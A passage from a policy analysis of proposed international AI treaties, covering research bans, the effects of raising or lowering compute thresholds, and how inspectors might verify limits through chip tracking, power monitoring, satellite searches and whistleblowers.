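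### Why the MIRI draft restricts research

If the thresholds kept falling, the treaty would eventually cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to slow algorithmic progress. Their draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers the design of more efficient AI chips and advances in making them. If the technical body bans a line of research, states may not fund, teach or publish it, or let anyone in their territory do so.

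Gradual improvement in algorithms would at least give warning that the thresholds were failing. A single large invention might make them fail without warning, and an approach outside deep learning could need so little compute that no threshold would cover it.

The most obvious objection is that governments should not ban the pursuit of knowledge. Scher and colleagues agree that doing so is "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to stop superintelligence. They cite precedents, including the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979, the US government tried to stop a magazine from explaining how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A law against publishing a better training algorithm would face the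 same constitutional challenge, and algorithms have far more peaceful uses than bomb designs.

Critics also fear that such powers would help authoritarian governments, since officials would track researchers and interview them about their work. Scher and colleagues concede that the powers could be abused, but reply that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. As safeguards, they propose narrow powers, shared international control and transparency. Their reply will persuade only people who think superintelligence is likely fairly soon, because anyone else would be accepting the certain harm of surveillance to prevent a speculative concentration of power.

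Enforcement is the practical difficulty. The draft suggests interviews, checks on where former AI researchers work, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Intelligence agencies could plausibly keep track of that many people. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. According to the draft's notes, a few researchers with ordinary hardware could still work on a new approach unnoticed.

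Barnett (2026), another co-author of the MIRI draft, adds in *The Closing Window* that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that states may not open classified programmes to inspectors. Barnett also thinks restrictions on people would be far less effective once AI systems can do the research themselves. Companies already use AI for a growing share of this work, so there may be little time left in which such restrictions could succeed.

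The evidence about scale weakens the case for a broad research ban, because a compute cap alone might slow progress to well below its past rate. Some case for a ban remains, because improvements in data and distillation depend less on growth in compute. Research on these would be a sensible place to start if states wanted a narrower ban.

### Who loses when a threshold moves

Lowering a threshold mainly hurts developers who have not yet built a strong model. If the ban in the MIRI draft fell from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, smaller developers could no longer train models in that range, while companies with older and larger models could keep selling them. The lower ban would protect the leaders from new competitors, although it would also stop their progress.

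Miotti and Wasil's treaty would ban possession and use as well as training, so the same cut would also outlaw existing models, at least 220 of them by the mid-2025 counts. Their owners would have to give up products that were legal the day before, and would therefore have a strong reason to lobby against any revision.

The treaty also needs a rule for training runs that are under way when a limit drops. The MIRI draft's articles on training and on emergency changes do not specify whether a run that inspectors approved at 8 × 10²³ FLOP may finish if the limit drops to 5 × 10²³ FLOP halfway through. Letting it finish would be fair to the developer but could defeat the purpose of an emergency cut. The treaty could instead require the developer to stop the run and provide compensation for the loss. Compensation would make developers less likely to hide a discovery that might trigger a cut.

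Raising a threshold would first help the owners of large data centres. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about a month on 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, and most hardware on that scale is in the United States and China. These two countries' governments, which would hold vetoes over the limits in the MIRI draft, would therefore gain most from agreeing to loosen them.

### What would justify a higher limit

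If states mistakenly raise a limit, they may be unable to reverse the effects, even by deleting the dangerous model that the higher limit allowed. Barnett explains that normal training leaves many copies of a model on different chips, and that nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. There is also no clear warning sign before the effects become irreversible.

The drafts therefore call for strong evidence. Scher and colleagues suggest a long record of success in alignment research and strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and say leaders may also want solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power. Aguirre's standard of provable safety is stricter, and may be impossible to meet for models whose workings nobody understands in detail. A track record is easier to achieve, but a method that has kept weak models safe for years could fail on a stronger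 one.

There is also a more modest case for raising a limit. MIRI set its thresholds low partly to allow for better algorithms before and during the agreement. If inspectors found that research had stopped, some of that allowance would be unnecessary. They could train a series of models with approved methods, test each one, and raise the limit by a small factor if the results matched their forecasts. But they would first need a much better measure of algorithmic progress, because nobody could tell from current estimates whether a threefold increase would use up spare margin or add to a danger that had already grown.

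## Whether breaches of each tier could be detected

To enforce the tiers, inspectors would have to check what declared data centres are computing, track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and find undeclared clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight proposals under these tasks and asked whether each task gets harder as facilities get smaller. They expect checking and tracking to remain feasible even under low thresholds. Searching for undeclared clusters works down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents and quickly becomes much harder below that. The MIRI draft's limit for undeclared clusters is 16 H100-equivalents, which is 625 times smaller.

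### Checking declared data centres

Inspectors know where declared chips are and can examine them in person. The MIRI draft allows for resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and instruments that measure power use and network traffic. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does similar work with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals, according to Scher and colleagues.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a regime to be sufficient, mainly because it has a reliable fallback. If inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the operator must switch them off. A lower threshold covers more owners and costs more to enforce, but doesn't make any one chip harder to watch. It is still unclear whether outside instruments can monitor every older chip that lacks built-in security.

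Switching chips off would also end the lawful services the draft is meant to preserve, so inspectors need to tell permitted work from forbidden work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, reports that software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, using data on power, networking and chip activity. At that accuracy, the software would misclassify 50 of every 1,000 jobs. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to mislead it.

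Inspectors also have to measure the compute used in a training run, since a run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP may be legal under the MIRI draft and one of 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP is not. One method is to repeat parts of the run. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records the data used between them. An inspector restarts training from one copy with the recorded data and checks that the result matches the next copy. If a random sample of intervals matches, the record is probably accurate, and the inspector can calculate the total compute from it. However, researchers have not yet proved these protocols secure, and the inspector needs access to secret models and data.

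*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests running confidential checks in a data centre that both sides have verified, and installing verification hardware in other data centres. According to the paper, this could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

### How ready the hardware is

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale and judged how well each would suit a treaty. The table gives some examples.

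| Mechanism | Purpose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Check chips and facilities in person | Deployable now |
| Power monitoring | Estimate computing from electricity use | Deployable now, for rough detection |
| Chip registry | Record each chip from factory to destruction | Near-term |
| On-chip metering | Count the operations a chip performs | Needs research and development |
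| Proof of training | Let inspectors replay parts of a run | Needs research and development |
| Hardware off-switch | Stop a chip whose licence has expired | Needs research and development |
| Joint authorisation | Block a run until several governments sign | Speculative |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms treaties most need are also the least mature. The exceptions are on-site inspection and power monitoring, which suit a treaty well and are ready now. A treaty could therefore begin with human inspectors, but it could not yet rely on chips to count their own operations.

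Metering matters most for tiers defined in FLOP. H100s already contain counters that track operations, but NVIDIA designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering by the chip's owner. Ansari cites an estimate that secure mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread, and puts the total at six to eight years or more, which means 2032 at the earliest. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, chip production will by then be too dispersed for a few governments to insist on the new designs.

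These ratings are Ansari's own reading of published work, and he took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Chipmakers and intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. Security may also not need to be perfect, since it could be enough for tampering to leave evidence, as it does with seals on nuclear equipment.

### Following chips to their owners

New chips are easier to track than old ones because few factories make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if tracking failed, governments could halt production. This fallback is reliable today because nobody could secretly build a factory able to make frontier AI chips. It would be less reliable if the training threshold fell so low that chips from a smaller, simpler factory were enough to exceed it, although such a factory would still be easier to find than a hidden cluster.

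Auditors could not follow every chip through resellers in several countries. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes tracing a random sample through contracts, shipping documents and delivery records. If a fraction *f* of the chips is missing and auditors trace *n* chips, the chance that the sample includes at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Suppose a manufacturer sells a million H100s and auditors try to trace a random sample of them. If 325,000 are missing, enough for a 90-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, a sample of ten has a 98 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. If 325 are missing, enough for 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time, auditors must sample about 9,200 for a 95 per cent chance. Detecting a breach of the lower cap takes far more work, but the sample is still less than 1 per cent of the chips sold.

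The best public figures on who owns the chips already in use come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI estimates total sales and assigns them to owners using company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this method links 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78 per cent, to a named company. It assigns another 1.1 million to Chinese buyers as a group, and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. These numbers are probably in H100-equivalents, a measure of computing capacity, rather than individual chips, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

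Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the total at that point, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. A treaty body could therefore reach most of the world's AI hardware through five companies. Barnett warns that selling more chips to small owners would make later consolidation much harder, and suggests steering small customers towards renting.

Knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are. In a separate project on large data centres, Epoch AI located facilities holding only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million. Its ownership figures for China also leave out smuggled chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports an estimate that smugglers evading American export controls brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If China joined a treaty, its authorities would have to help find these chips, but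 other governments would still want to know where they had gone before trusting a Chinese register.

Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. To rule out a hidden 90-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP by tracing alone, a treaty body would have to account for all but about 325,000 of the 20.2 million chips (1.6 per cent). To rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, it would have to account for all but about 325.

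Chips that report their own location would help detect breaches. In one design, a server at a known place sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. This could show that a chip has left the region, but not that it has left a declared building. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

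The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some way of tracking advanced chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA staff told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

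### Finding undeclared clusters

A physical search works only if a data centre looks different from other buildings. One with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) around the clock and needs large cooling equipment, but the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Few buildings of that size have cooling towers, so it stands out in satellite images. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel. At 100, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, a data centre can't be recognised from the outside.

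Electricity use is also less informative for smaller data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, which is the power that 100 H100-equivalents need. Millions of ordinary businesses also use about 0.1 MW. Even when a search finds a data centre, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, satellite images are unlikely to show whether it holds AI chips or other computers, so somebody has to go inside to check.

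The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on only one test of software that identifies data centres in satellite images. The software recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The sample apparently contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the detection threshold could be as low as about 3,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis, that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

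However, recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than searching a whole country for one. Epoch AI looks for data centres in news reports and databases as well as images. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes its warning that some will be too obscure to find, especially below 100 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten consider detection reliable at a tenth of that size.

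All these estimates assume that nobody is hiding the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the top of that range difficult to conceal. They say this question needs much more research.

### What the detection limits mean for each tier

The table combines these findings with the time each cluster would take to reach three thresholds, assuming H100s at 40 per cent utilisation.

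| Undeclared cluster | Chance of finding it from outside | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | High; difficult to conceal | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 H100s | Fairly high unless concealed | 42 minutes | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 H100s | Much lower | 7 hours | 29 days | 80 years |
| 100 H100s | Very low | 3 days | 10 months | 800 years |
| 16 H100s | Very low | 18 days | 5 years | 5,000 years |

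A ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP would be hard to break undetected, because a cluster small enough to escape notice would need at least eight years to exceed the limit. A government could exceed it sooner if it managed to conceal a much larger cluster. *A Narrow Path* also prohibits clusters with more computing power than about 10,100 H100s, which is almost exactly the size below which detection starts to fail.

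A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP is much harder to verify. At full utilisation, 1,000 H100s would reach the limit in about 12 days, and a few hundred could do so within months. Physical searches work worst on clusters of this size. Searching from outside would also often be too slow for larger clusters, since 10,000 H100s would reach the limit in three days. Inspectors would need to find such a cluster while its owner was still assembling it.

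No search could detect breaches of the MIRI draft's oversight threshold of 10²² FLOP, because sixteen H100s can exceed it, and an owner may lawfully keep that many at home or in an office. Breaches of the higher oversight thresholds are only somewhat easier to detect. *A Narrow Path* requires a licence at 10²⁵ FLOP. A 90-day run of that size takes about 3,250 H100s, a third of the number in a cluster that inspectors could expect to find.

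Weak detection is less of a problem for oversight tiers than for bans. Most developers who need a licence want to sell or publish their models, and a model whose size and abilities don't fit its declared training compute would attract suspicion. If an unlicensed run does go unnoticed, the authority has failed to review one model, which may well be harmless, whereas an unnoticed run above the ban may mean the treaty has failed at its main purpose. Detection therefore matters most for bans, but enforcing a low ban would require finding some of the clusters that are hardest to detect.

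The low cap also depends on the MIRI draft's ban on research, which is even harder to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that the research needs relatively few chips.

### Whether several weak methods add up

For international checks on small clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, Scher and colleagues rate satellites and electricity monitoring as no help, but sales records, intelligence on the black market and whistleblowers as very useful. Their draft promises whistleblowers asylum and protection from retaliation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, so records from the suppliers of those components could also expose a hidden site.

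MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) addresses the risk of someone spreading a forbidden training run over many small sites. It extends the definition of a covered cluster to include any with more memory than sixteen H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes. According to MIRI's simulations, this change would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many sites. The evader would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians to visit them. MIRI concludes that chip consolidation, whistleblowers and inspections together make it "highly unlikely" that such an operation would stay secret.

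Staff are more likely to expose a frontier-scale project than a run just above 10²⁴ FLOP, which involves far fewer people. If each participant had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting the project, the chance of at least one report would be 87 per cent with a staff of 200 and 18 per cent with a staff of 20.

Combining detection methods helps. If five independent methods each have a 20 per cent chance of exposing a hidden cluster in a given year, together they have a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵). But if the cluster trains for only 29 days, the chance of exposing it during the run is about 8 per cent. If its owner also spent a year acquiring chips and preparing the site, the chance of exposing it before the run ended would be about 70 per cent. Most of the chance of detection would therefore come from monitoring purchases and construction. Real methods are also less independent than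 this example assumes, since a government that can silence whistleblowers can probably falsify sales records too.

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors can follow up a suspicion with a challenge inspection, which the member must admit within 24 hours. They may make at most 20 such visits a year in any one country. Thousands of buildings might hold 100 chips, so inspectors would need good tips. MIRI's April article describes the United States and China as able to inspect sites at random or on suspicion, but the draft requires the whole Executive Council to agree. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention it takes a large majority to stop one.

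No technical result can settle how much undetected cheating is acceptable. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a full nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and the two sides never agreed on a full ban. Negotiators on AI would similarly have to decide how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to detect, how reliably and how soon.

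Daley also warns that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Data that reveal a forbidden training run may also expose military work or a company's methods, so governments will restrict access. Their rivals will then be less certain of compliance and demand more intrusive checks. A government that mainly wants warning of very large projects might accept a search that misses clusters below 10,000 H100-equivalents, but one that fears that a single hidden run could cause extinction probably would not. It would need the intrusive checks that other governments are most likely to refuse.
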